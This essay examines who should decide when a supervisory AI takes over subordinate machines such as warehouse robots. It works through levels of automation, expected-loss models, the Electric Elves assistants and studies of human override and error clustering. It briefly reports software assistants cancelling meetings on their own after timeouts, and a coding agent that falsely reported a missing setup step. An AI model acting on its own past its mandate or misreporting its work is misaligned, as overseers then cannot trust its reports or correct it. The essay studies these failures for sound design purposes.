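# Who should decide when a supervisory AI takes control of subordinate machines

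## The question and the terms it needs

A supervisory AI is a system that directs many subordinate machines, such as warehouse robots, self-driving cars, drones or the controllers in a chemical plant, and can take control of any of them. The machines usually run themselves, but when one goes wrong, or seems to, somebody has to decide whether it should keep doing so. Designers can give that decision to the AI, keep it with human operators, or let either make it.

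Suppose an AI directs 100 robots in a warehouse. It tells each robot which shelf to fetch and which aisle to use, and the robot does its own steering and braking. Robot 47 starts stopping every few metres with nothing visible in front of it. Dust may have covered a sensor, or the robot may be detecting spilled oil that is missing from the AI's map. The AI can bypass the robot's software and drive the wheels directly. So can the shift operator, one person with a screen and a joystick.

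The AI here is a supervisor, meaning a person or system that directs several machines and can take control of any of them. Robot 47 is a subordinate machine, which normally runs itself under that direction. A takeover occurs when one party replaces another as the source of a machine's commands, and takeover authority is the right to decide when this happens. This authority is separate from driving the machine afterward. The AI might decide that robot 47 needs taking over and let the operator drive, or the operator might decide and let the AI drive. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) similarly distinguishes between the agent that performs a task, the agent that answers for the outcome, and the agent that may change how the task gets done or who does it.

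### Five parts of one decision

Deciding who takes over a faulty robot, say robot 47 in a warehouse of 100, has five parts, and the warehouse can give each to a different party. The first is noticing the fault, which the AI can do by comparing robot 47 with the other 99, the operator by watching a camera, or the robot through its own diagnostics. The second is choosing which machine to take over, which matters when robots 12 and 80 are also faulty and there is only one joystick. The third is taking control, which means switching the robot from one source of commands to another. The fourth is handing control back. The fifth is setting, and if necessary changing, the rule that governs the other four. For instance, a manager could delegate most of the other parts by setting a rule that the AI may take over any robot that stops ten times in a minute, unless a person is standing in the aisle.

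*Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) treats the authority to start automation and the authority to end it as separate matters. In the prototype, a person at a laptop chose how independent each of two mobile robots should be, and each robot had some freedom within that setting.

A robot that gets control back may have an outdated record of its surroundings, a risk that is easy to underrate. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) describes a robot that does most of a job alone while a person takes over the hard parts. When the person returns control, the robot has no record of what changed. In the paper's example from a simulated space station, the user wants the left arm to pick up a light but commands the right arm by mistake, and it closes on a fire extinguisher. The user corrects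 the error and continues the task, but the robot's memory might still list the hand holding the extinguisher as empty. The remedy was an extra check of the other arms, which updates the memory. Unlike the human in this example, an AI supervisor could log every command it sent, so less should go unrecorded, but robot 47's own record of the floor could still go out of date while something else drove it.

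### Who may start a takeover

A system-initiated takeover is one that an automated system decides on. A human-initiated takeover is one that a person decides on. Under mixed-initiative control, either may start one. Between the pure cases lie several arrangements in which one party acts and the other has some say, and the usual tool for describing them is a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, originated. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a simplified version. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at levels 2 to 4 it offers options or a recommendation and the person acts. The upper six levels fit the warehouse like this:

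| Level | What the AI does about robot 47 | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Proposes a takeover and waits | Approve it; otherwise nothing happens |
| 6 | Announces a takeover and starts a countdown | Veto it before time runs out |
| 7 | Takes over, then always reports it | Read the report |
| 8 | Takes over and reports only on request | Ask |
| 9 | Takes over and chooses whether to report | Read the report, if one comes |
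| 10 | Takes over and disregards the operator | Nothing |

At level 5, the supervisory AI takes control only if the operator approves. At level 6, it takes control unless the operator vetoes the takeover in time, and at level 7 it takes control and then informs the operator. An operator who is looking elsewhere therefore blocks a takeover at level 5 but allows it at level 6. Inagaki also places the boundary of human authority between these two levels, since designs from level 6 upwards break the principle of human-centred automation that a person should have the final say. That seems right for a busy warehouse, where nobody may use a ten-second veto over one robot in a hundred.

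Strictly, a veto is the power to stop or reverse a takeover that another party has started. An operator who can take back control of robot 47 a minute after the takeover therefore also has a veto, though the scale has no level for it.

One installation can offer several of these settings. The Aegis system, which defends warships, has a manual mode, a mode that automates everything except pressing the fire button, and a mode that acts without an operator because the time to react is too short. Inagaki uses Aegis to illustrate a distinction from the 1980s between "executive logic", where the computer prepares an action and a person approves it, and "emergency logic", where the computer acts without approval. Whoever selects the mode largely decides in advance whether a person or the computer has the authority to act.

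In mixed initiative, as Goodrich and colleagues describe it, the machine can start a task without waiting for an instruction and can end a behaviour even if the operator started it. A thesis, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, describes a shared form in which human and computer exchange suggestions and approvals. Neither version makes the two parties equal. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) sets out a model of one person and one machine in which the machine can get control from the person only if both agree, while the person may override the machine without its agreement.

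### Terms that change meaning between papers

Adjustable autonomy is the general name for designs in which a machine's independence can change during operation. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) uses the term in about this sense, for any entity that varies its own independence by passing decisions to others. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) restricts it to systems where only humans can make the change, and calls the reverse "AI-initiative" or "sliding autonomy". *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) uses it as another name for adaptive automation and allows either the user or an algorithm to change the level. Saying that a fleet "has adjustable autonomy" therefore doesn't specify who may take over one of its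 robots.

In adaptable automation, a person changes the degree of automation, while in adaptive automation the system changes it. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the aircraft autopilot, which the operator can adjust at any time, as an example of adaptable automation. O'Hara and Higgins, in a research letter for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, define adaptive automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation, triggered by conditions such as poor task performance or a high workload. Feigh and colleagues explain the distinction but then use "adaptive" for both kinds.

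Two other phrases are easy to misread. Kortenkamp and colleagues use "mixed initiative" in their title, but in the system they had built so far, the human started the changes in the robot's level of autonomy, so those takeovers were human-initiated. In Goodrich's paper, "management by consent" describes how automation ends. The person agrees to a limited task, and the machine switches itself off when the task is done. Feigh's "management by permission" is the more familiar idea of asking before acting.

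### Directions of transfer

Who loses control also matters. An AI can take control from a machine, as when the warehouse AI takes robot 47. A machine can take it from a human, as in the collision-avoidance system Inagaki describes for combat aircraft, which warns the pilot to pull up and flies the manoeuvre itself if the pilot does not respond. A human can take it from a machine, as the shift operator would with the joystick. *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for teams of different robots, also lets a human take control. Its robots run themselves whenever possible, and when one needs help, an operator can send it to a position, trigger a prepared behaviour or drive it directly.

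AI taking control from a machine is the least studied of these. Scerri and colleagues say that the general problem covers transfers from any entity to any other, but note in a footnote that they will mostly deal with software agents and human users. Goodrich and colleagues come closer to this case with an "interface agent", a program between operator and robot that could change the robot's level of autonomy when the operator's workload left a set range. But the agent was meant to relieve the operator, and it did not drive the robot.

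Findings about people will apply only partly to the warehouse AI. A person who takes over from a machine may have to look up, find the right screen and work out what is happening. An AI that has been reading robot 47's sensors all along should lose much less time on these steps. But it could make the same mistakes as the robot if both rely on the same wrong map.

Some help involves no takeover. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a self-driving vehicle advice or answers without steering or braking it. Sometimes nobody is in control. A machine that receives no valid commands enters its fallback state, such as stopping or pulling over. If the link drops halfway through the AI's takeover of robot 47, what the robot does next depends on its fallback state, regardless of who held authority.

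### Where the ideas came from

Designers long divided work between people and machines using lists of what each does better, of which Fitts's 1951 list is the best known. Such a list assigns each task permanently to one or the other. Inagaki traces the alternative to a 1974 US Air Force project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in cockpits. The researchers kept finding situations in which the pilot and the computer had each chosen a reasonable course of action, but the two conflicted. Rouse, whose account Inagaki quotes, recalled that this led them to see that if either could do a task acceptably, the task need not belong permanently to one of them.

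Sheridan and Verplank's report, published four years later, was about human operators controlling undersea vehicles remotely, but researchers went on to use its levels of automation in other settings. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed choosing a level separately for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Under that scheme, the warehouse AI could detect faults without human involvement but still need approval before acting on a robot. A US National Research Council committee reasoned similarly about air traffic control. It wanted information gathering and analysis to be highly automated but most decisions left to human controllers. Feigh and colleagues object that a level on the scale does not capture who holds authority or who is responsible, and that some systems do not fit on the scale at all.

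From the late 1990s, robotics and AI researchers studied the question under the names adjustable autonomy and mixed initiative. An instructive early failure came in work by Scerri and colleagues on Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California. In an early version, each assistant learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. If the user did not answer within five minutes, the assistant decided anyway. One assistant wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and one meeting was postponed almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Control here passed from software to a human and back on a timer, so the cases offer little evidence about driving a machine. They are relevant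 to any rule that treats an operator's silence as permission, because the software often knew too little to act well when the timer expired. The later version used a mathematical model to plan whole sequences of transfers and considered how delay would affect the rest of the team. It also let users forbid or require particular actions, because they had asked for a say in the rule.

### The case for each side

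Inagaki thought qualitative argument could not settle who should hold the authority, and called for mathematical models, simulations and experiments instead. Qualitative arguments are still useful for identifying what this work has to measure.

One argument for letting the AI decide is that it can read data from all 100 robots at once, at any hour, and act in a fraction of a second, while an operator who is helping robot 12 is not watching robot 47. Banik and Hovakimyan describe automation as consistent and cheap, whereas human control may be expensive. Rouse argued in 1988 that people are likely to have the least capacity to manage an automated aid when they need it most. For example, if six robots fail together, a rule that requires the operator's consent for each takeover gives the operator six more decisions to make when they are already busiest.

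The argument for the operator is about context and accountability. The operator may know that a contractor washed the aisle an hour ago, which no database records, and may see at once why robot 47 keeps stopping. Contreras and colleagues note that autonomous systems are limited by their prior knowledge and their ability to adapt. Inagaki points out that computers also fail through broken hardware, software errors or bad data. An AI that acts on a bad map could take over thirty healthy robots before anybody noticed. It also matters who answers for the result if robot 47 hits someone, and *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy* lists preserved accountability among the reasons to keep a human in the lead.

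## When control should change hands: decision models

The simplest mathematical model of the kind Inagaki wanted compares the average loss under each arrangement. Suppose software in the warehouse raises an alarm whenever a robot seems faulty, and either the supervisory AI or the operator decides whether to take over the robot. The following calculation uses made-up figures.

An alarm is real with probability p. The operator handles a real fault in time with probability h, and takes over needlessly on a false alarm with probability f. A missed fault costs L and a needless takeover costs C. If the AI seizes the robot at every alarm and always succeeds, the only cost comes from false alarms, and the expected loss per alarm is

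(1 − p)C.

If the operator decides, some real faults get through but most healthy robots keep working, and the expected loss is

p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fC.

With p = 0.2, f = 0.1, L = 100 and C = 5, the loss per alarm is 4.0 if the AI is in charge. It is 6.4 with an operator who catches 70% of real faults and 1.4 with one who catches 95%. The operator does better than the AI when the share of real faults caught, h, is above 0.82. The same warehouse might therefore do best with the AI in charge on a hectic shift, when the operator misses more faults, and the operator in charge on a quiet one.

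The AI's takeover can also fail. If it rescues a faulty robot with probability s instead of always, its loss rises by p(1 − s)L, and the operator does better whenever h is greater than s − 0.18. The operator can be up to 18 percentage points less reliable than the AI without doing worse, because leaving healthy robots alone saves 3.6 per alarm, which offsets the loss from 18 points of lower reliability. A takeover can also cause an accident, for example if the AI drives a healthy robot into a shelf that its map shows in the wrong place. Such accidents add more to the AI's loss than to the operator's, because the AI seizes ten times as many healthy robots.

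| Change to the example | AI always seizes | Operator, h = 0.7 | Operator, h = 0.95 | Operator does better if h is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| AI fails to rescue 10% of faulty robots | 6.0 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| 2% of needless takeovers cause an accident costing 100 | 5.6 | 6.56 | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| Only 2% of alarms are real | 4.9 | 1.09 | 0.59 | Any value |

In the last row, nearly all alarms are false, so even an operator who missed every real fault would lose less than an AI that seized a robot at every alarm. A sensible AI would be more selective. If it caught 90% of real faults and seized 30% of healthy robots, it would lose 3.2 in the original example, and the operator would need to catch more than 86% of faults to do better.

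Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) published a general version of this comparison in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. Their method needs the rates of misses and false alarms for both the person and the automation, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. It can also compare two modes of automation. They also discuss criteria other than expected value, which could matter to a warehouse owner who would accept many needless stops to avoid one death.

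### Whether a person must have the final say

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probabilities to test the rule that a human must always have final authority over automation. They studied a machine taking control from a human in two driving situations where a car's computer classifies the driver's behavior as a mistake.

In the first, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver does not brake. If the computer detects unsafe traffic, it checks whether the driver is braking, and if not, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. The chance that a warning prevents the accident is the product of three probabilities: that the computer detects the danger, that it detects the driver's failure to brake, and that the driver responds to the warning. Automatic braking removes the third factor. As an invented example, if the computer detects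 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake, and 80% of drivers respond in time, warnings prevent about 75% of these accidents and automatic braking about 94%.

In the second situation, a driver is about to change lanes in front of a faster vehicle. The computer works in the opposite order here, first inferring the driver's intention, perhaps from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checking whether the lane is clear. It can respond with a warning, with "soft protection" that stiffens the steering wheel but still lets the driver turn it, or with "hard protection" that temporarily ignores the driver's steering. Hard protection prevents the most accidents, again because it does not depend on what the driver does next.

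These rankings hold for any values of the probabilities, since multiplying by one more probability cannot make a product larger. But they assume that the computer's braking or steering works whenever it is triggered. The actual figures also assume that the computer's errors in judging the traffic are independent of its errors in judging the driver, and a supervisory AI could easily violate this assumption. If it judges both the aisle and robot 47's behaviour from the same faulty map, one error can corrupt both judgements, and multiplying the two probabilities gives the wrong figure.

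The chance of intervening wrongly is the same for warnings and for action, but the consequences differ. A false warning is annoying, while needless emergency braking may get the car hit from behind. If the computer wrongly intervenes in a safe lane change, hard protection prevents the move, while soft protection only makes it harder. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that the computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but this leaves a warned driver less time to react. Automatic braking needs no reaction time, so the computer can wait longer before braking. The same would be true of an AI that drives a robot's wheels directly.

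Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that machine-initiated takeover is "effective and indispensable" for avoiding accidents in these situations. That is fair for emergencies too short for a person to respond, and it shows that always giving humans the final authority would allow some avoidable accidents. It does not settle who should have authority in general, because their equations leave out how often each situation occurs and how bad each outcome is. Suppose a car passes through 10,000 safe moments for every dangerous one, and the computer misreads one safe moment in 1,000. The car would brake needlessly ten times for every real emergency, and whether that is worthwhile depends on values like L and C.

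Drivers' acceptance also differed between the two situations. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, where the computer never made a mistake, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They suggest letting the machine start the takeover and the person reverse it, as with soft protection. An operator who was halfway through driving Robot 47 might also object to losing control, though the robot itself would not.

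A more basic objection is that the probabilities may be unknown. Inagaki quotes Sheridan's 2002 remark that the data needed to compare people with machines depend on context and are "mostly unavailable". Sheridan was talking about Fitts's list, but an expected-loss calculation needs the same kind of data. Inagaki and Sheridan add that no single alarm threshold will suit every driver, because skill and attitudes to risk vary.

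A fleet that logs every alarm is in a better position than a car designer, though perhaps by less than it seems. If an operator has caught 82 of the last 100 real faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 90%, and the right answer in the example above changes within that range. Recording 100 serious faults could take years. A rate measured when robots fail one at a time is also little help in predicting what happens when six fail together.

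### When the person does not answer

In the models above, a slow or absent operator counts as one more missed fault. Scerri and colleagues worked out what to do while waiting for the operator. In their approach, a decision could pass from software to a human and back. They met the problem in Electric Elves, software office assistants that cancelled the wrong meetings.

The assistants' five-minute limit was meant to fix an earlier fault. At first, an assistant that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues wasted time at meetings waiting for a message that never came. The limit ended the waiting, but it also led one assistant to volunteer Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give.

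Both versions allowed only one handover. If the software hands a decision to a person and waits, the plan fails when the person has no signal or has not read the message, but if the software keeps the decision, it may choose badly. A fixed time limit helps only if the software's own decision is acceptable when the time runs out.

Scerri and colleagues replaced this with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps. Some steps give the decision to a person (H) or to the software agent (A). Others, marked D, change the team's arrangements to allow more time, for example by postponing the meeting. H(5)A means asking the person and letting the software decide if no answer comes within five minutes. ADH means the software tries first, delays the deadline if it cannot decide, and then asks the person.

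Scoring a strategy requires four things: how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely each party is to answer by a given moment, what it costs to keep everyone else waiting, and what a delay costs and gains. For a plan that asks a person until time T and then lets the software decide, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + (chance of no answer by T) × [Q_A − W(T)].

Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until then. The first part covers every moment at which the human might answer, and the second covers the case where the human doesn't answer.

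In a made-up case, Robot 47 is blocking an aisle, and someone must decide whether to drive it out or send a technician. The operator's decision is worth 10 and the AI's is worth 5. The operator has a 50% chance of answering in any given minute. Robots are queueing behind the blockage, so the total loss from waiting roughly doubles each minute, from 1 after one minute to 3 after two and 7 after three.

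If the AI decides at once, the result is worth 5. Giving the operator one minute to answer first raises this to 6.5, and two minutes raises it to 6.75. With three minutes, the value falls to 6.38 because the loss from the queue outweighs the benefit of waiting longer. If the AI waits indefinitely, the expected loss keeps growing, because the loss from waiting doubles as fast as the chance of continued silence halves. If the AI can send the other robots down another aisle, this lowers the value by 0.5 but prevents any loss from waiting for the first two minutes. The best plan is then to reroute them, give the operator four minutes to answer, and have the AI decide if no answer comes, which is worth 8.69.

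Scerri and colleagues proved several general results about such plans. The software should eventually take a decision back if, at some point, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the person's decision and its own. Less obviously, it should sometimes wait indefinitely. If the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate and the person is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the last, the case for waiting is the same after an hour as at the start.

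Delaying a decision to give a person more time to answer is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because someone who is almost certain to reply does not need the extra time and someone who will probably never reply will not use it. The best number of delays varies from case to case, and more elaborate plans are not always better. In tests with between 3 and 25 randomly generated decision makers, the best strategy involved more than one transfer about 70% of the time. When waiting did very little harm, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the most competent party and leave it there. When waiting did a great deal of harm, it was usually to give that party a brief chance and then take the decision back.

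The Electric Elves researchers estimated that users took about five minutes to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. They used these estimates to score simple strategies for different meetings. For a small meeting in which the user had an active part and was still in the office, letting the software decide scored 14.8, asking the user and waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking the user before letting the software decide scored 41.9. If the user had left the department, waiting indefinitely scored about −60 million. For a large meeting that the absent user would only have listened to, asking first scored no better than letting the software decide immediately, and adding a postponement roughly halved the score.

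These scores also explain why the five-minute rule seemed reasonable. It does well when the software's judgement is about as good as the user's, but badly when the user's is ten times better, as it may be for an important meeting.

The later system chose its steps with a Markov decision process, a method that works out the best next action for every situation the system might reach, given the probabilities of what could follow. Each meeting had about 2,800 possible situations, defined by factors such as the time, the user's location and previous delays. A mistaken cancellation carried a high penalty, so the software asked before cancelling. The penalty grew with each postponement, and a fourth was in effect forbidden. As the penalty for rescheduling increased, the software at first consulted users more and then less, because it could safely decide alone when the penalty was low and safely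 reject the change when it was very high.

Ten users relied on the system from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, the software made at least half of the postponements without being told to. It never repeated the four serious failures, and its remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging evidence from real use, but it comes from one research group that included the system's designers, and there was no comparison group. Some users began arriving a minute or two early, in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting. In *Electric Elves* (2008), Tambe, Bowring and colleagues drew lessons from the project about privacy and social norms as well as autonomy.

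A simple rule was good enough for one of the assistants' jobs, running auctions to decide who would present at research meetings. Costs and response times for these auctions hardly varied from week to week. When the researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided, the auctions closed within a few hours of when they would have before. A warehouse with similarly stable conditions might need only a well-chosen timer.

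Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that the method plans each decision as if it were the only one, which is a serious limitation for fleets. A person given many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly, so an AI that asked about 20 robots would have to account for the queue it was creating.

### An operator who may not override

In the office system, the software decided when to ask and when to stop waiting. In Flip-Team, a 2026 model by Banik and Hovakimyan, control passes in both directions between one human and one machine, but only the human may take it without the other's agreement. The model allows for the possibility that the human won't use this power.

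The model represents this hesitation with a single number, the operator's override propensity. If the machine has not asked for help, an override takes effect only with this probability. If the machine has asked for help and the operator chooses to take over, the handover always works. The number stands in for trust, workload and the importance of the task, which the model does not represent separately.

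The paper's central threshold is the cost of a human takeover divided by this propensity. In the paper's own test, with the costs simplified to plain numbers, a takeover costs 0.3 for the effort of switching attention. Giving control to the person may save more than that from then on, compared with leaving the machine in control, but an override delivers the saving only some of the time. If the propensity is 0.7, the saving must therefore be greater than 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, for an override to be worthwhile. If the propensity is 0.3, the saving must be greater than 1.0.

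An agreed handover carries a total penalty of 0.5 and always takes effect. For the operator with a propensity of 0.7, overriding is the best choice when the saving is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handover is better above that range. For the operator with a propensity of 0.3, overriding is never the best choice, because an agreed handover is already worthwhile at a saving of 0.5. The threshold propensity is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6. Below it, Banik and Hovakimyan recommend alerting the operator or making takeovers easier instead of relying on an override.

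They tested the full model on a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, which had to descend to a target height. The simulated human controller corrected errors quickly at a high cost, and the autonomous one corrected them slowly and cheaply. The authors set the override propensity at 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the main descent and 0.4 near the end. Averaged over 1,000 random starting positions, the total costs were:

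| Rule | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than constant human control and 11% lower than constant machine control. The paper's conclusion gives much larger reductions, 35% and 47%, which do not match these costs. The worst result came from switching to the human whenever the error passed a fixed limit, a rule many designers might try first. This rule did not account for the cost of switching or the chance that the human would not act, and it did worse than never switching.

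This tests the mathematics more than it tests people. The descent lasted three seconds, in 30 steps of a tenth of a second, and control changed hands almost twice in that time, which is unrealistic for a human operator. The authors say they have not calibrated the override propensity on real operators and leave experiments with people to future work.

They do propose estimating it during operation, by counting how often the person overrides the machine when the machine has control and has not asked for help. That count could mislead, because an attentive operator watching a reliable machine will rarely override it, and would look the same in the data as one who has stopped paying attention. A better estimate would count only the occasions when an override was needed, but somebody would first have to identify them.

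A supervisory AI with the authority to take over robot 47 will do so with little hesitation, nearly every time its rule requires it, so its propensity to act is close to 1 and the threshold is about equal to the cost of the takeover. Dividing that cost by the propensity matters for the human above the AI, who is supposed to override it but has 99 other robots to look after.

### Errors that come in clusters

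The opening example fixed the probability that an alarm is real at 20%, but in practice it may rise and fall. With the same prices, an operator who catches 70% of faults should decide when fewer than about 13% of alarms are real, and a perfectly reliable AI should decide when more are. If one confirmed fault in robot 47 makes another more likely, authority might have to change during the shift.

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of clustering in AI agents that work on long projects. In their setting, a human takes control from the agent and later gives it back. In one example, a coding agent working on a Java software kit tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. The agent later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had inspected the code containing that step.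 They call the first mistake an action error and the second a state error, meaning a false belief about the project.

They modeled such errors with a Hawkes process, in which the current error rate is a baseline plus a contribution from every past error, and these contributions fade with time. An action error can raise the risk of state errors as well as further action errors.

To see whether this memory improves prediction, they fitted models with and without the incident history to two sets of records, and gave both models the same information about context. The first set, AgentLogs, had 163 coding sessions. They held back 78 of these for testing, which contained 52 errors. The second, ODCV-Bench, had 950 runs of agents doing tasks with conflicting goals, and the agents failed at 270 of 9,017 decisions. The models with memory predicted the held-back data better in both sets, and the 90%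 intervals for the improvement excluded zero.

This supports the idea that recent errors are a warning sign, but it does not show that one error causes the next. A difficult part of a project could produce several errors independently, even after allowing for context. The paper describes its analysis as exploratory and its error labels as provisional, and the larger test set was chosen after some earlier exploration of models. More direct evidence comes from other experiments it cites, in which planting mistakes in a language model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate. That effect did not appear in the tested versions that reasoned at length before answering.

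The paper uses this to model when to delegate. Either the AI works alone, or a human directs the work and chooses how much effort to spend checking it. Human control is more expensive, but the model assumes that checking makes errors less likely to spread. A learning program uses the history of incidents to adjust the rate at which control changes hands, rather than setting an exact time. At a rate of two switches an hour, for example, there would be a 63% chance of a handover within 30 minutes. This is closer to deciding how to staff a project, and the paper says it is unsuitable for emergency stops.

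In simulations, the learned policy did better than leaving either the AI or the human in control throughout. On a combined measure of quality, cost and risk, it scored −93.6 when the AI started in control, compared with −98.1 for permanent AI control. When the human started, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for permanent human control. Without the detailed memory of when incidents occurred, the policy scored −97.2 from the human start, which was worse than permanent human control. The memory helped this learning method but not two others given the same amount of training.

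The best amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly errors clustered. When the simulation started with the AI in charge, the learned policy put the human in control 0.9% of the time at half the baseline strength of clustering, 46.4% at the baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 25% below its baseline to 25% above cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. An organisation that misjudged either quantity could therefore choose the wrong staffing even with the right method. The simulator also assumed that checking reduces later errors, so its results cannot show how well human supervision would reduce them in practice.

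The model also assumes that the supervisor sees each incident promptly and knows its type. Yan and colleagues note that if detection is slow, errors can build up before anyone takes over, which may make continuous supervision more valuable than waiting for warning signs. The coding example shows that this assumption is strong. The failed attempt to read a file was visible at once, but the false report about the missing setup step looked like any other report, and recognising it required comparing it with code the agent had read earlier.

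A warehouse AI would have the same difficulty. It can count every time robot 47 brakes for no reason, but if the robot puts boxes on the wrong shelves, nobody may find out until a customer complains. If the AI and the robot use the same incorrect map, the AI may record the misplaced boxes as successful deliveries and lower its estimate of the risk when it should raise it.

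## Which machine to take over first: models of limited attention

When several robots need a takeover at once, somebody has to choose the order, even if every takeover is worthwhile. A supervisory AI may be able to drive many robots at once, so the main shortage is of human attention. That shortage matters whenever the AI needs a person to approve takeovers, handle the hard ones or check its work.

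### How many machines one person can handle

In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple way to estimate the limit. A robot's neglect time is how long it can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. The number of robots one person can handle is the fan-out:

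fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

The division gives the number of other robots the person can deal with while the first runs by itself, and the 1 counts that first robot. If each case takes 30 seconds and a robot then runs for 24.5 minutes, the fan-out is 49 + 1 = 50, so two operators could manage a warehouse of 100 robots with no time to spare.

Neglect time and interaction time depend on the operator and the surroundings as well as the robot. Neglect time shrinks on a crowded floor, and an operator who distrusts a robot will step in sooner. Slowing every robot down would raise neglect time, and therefore fan-out, without moving any more boxes. Interaction time is also hard to observe because most of it is spent thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore measured fan-out and used the equation to calculate interaction time. For example, if a person can keep five robots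 going and each runs unattended for 60 seconds, each interaction must take about 15 seconds.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the robots take turns perfectly. In the warehouse, each operator would be busy every second of the shift, and each robot would have to need help just as the operator finished with the last one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. That alone would cut 50 robots per operator to 35. Their own correction adds the time a machine spends waiting for attention:

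fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each warehouse robot waits 30 seconds on average before an operator gets to it, fan-out falls from 50 to about 25.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulation where 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervised four drones attacking ground targets. The drones always steered themselves, and people changed their plans and approved or vetoed their actions. On average, drones waited 35 seconds because the person was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the person had not noticed that the drone needed attention. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning software. The drop was still 36% when the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version pointed out upcoming busy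 periods and recommended schedule changes, but people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked other problems. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but unnoticed problems caused well over half of the waiting on both easy and hard missions.

An alarm can remove much of that delay. In an experiment reported in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while doing sums. They took longer to notice that the robot had stopped when it followed a planned path by itself than when they drove it by hand. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference. A supervisory AI that reads every robot's sensors could raise such alarms for a whole warehouse, but the problems it flagged would then form a queue.

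### Sixty requests and two operators

Suppose 60 of the 100 robots need help at the same moment. A single event can cause this kind of surge. A power cut in San Francisco, for example, led to a backlog of requests from robotaxis. Two operators who spend 30 seconds on each case finish four cases a minute, so the last robot waits 15 minutes. If each robot is safe for only three minutes, the operators help 12 in time and 48 too late, even though they could just manage all 100 robots when requests arrived evenly.

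Now suppose 12 of the 60 are dangerous. They are creeping towards an oil spill and will hit something after three minutes, while the other 48 will only block an aisle. The operators have just enough time to save all 12, if they know which ones to help.

If they help robots in order of arrival, and that order is unrelated to danger, then on average one in five of those they help will be dangerous, and they will save 2.4.

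Operators who choose for themselves have to look at the robots first. Suppose checking a robot's camera takes five seconds and always shows whether the robot is in danger. An operator who checks robots in random order and helps only those in danger spends five seconds looking at each one and has a one-in-five chance of spending another 30 helping it, for an average of 11 seconds per robot. In three minutes the two operators check about 33 robots and save about 6.5.

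Software that estimates risk can spare operators some of the checking. Suppose it flags 20 robots, of which ten are dangerous. Operators who help 12 of the flagged robots without checking save six. If they check each flagged robot first and skip the harmless ones, they save nine.

But if the spill is missing from the software's map, the software might flag 20 harmless robots. Operators who followed it would then save none of the dangerous robots, which is worse than going in order of arrival. Two operators judging separately would probably make different mistakes, but a shared risk score sends both to the wrong place at once. Operators who check the cameras each need 50 seconds to find out that the whole list is wrong. If they are then allowed to leave the list, they still have time to save between five and six of the dangerous robots.

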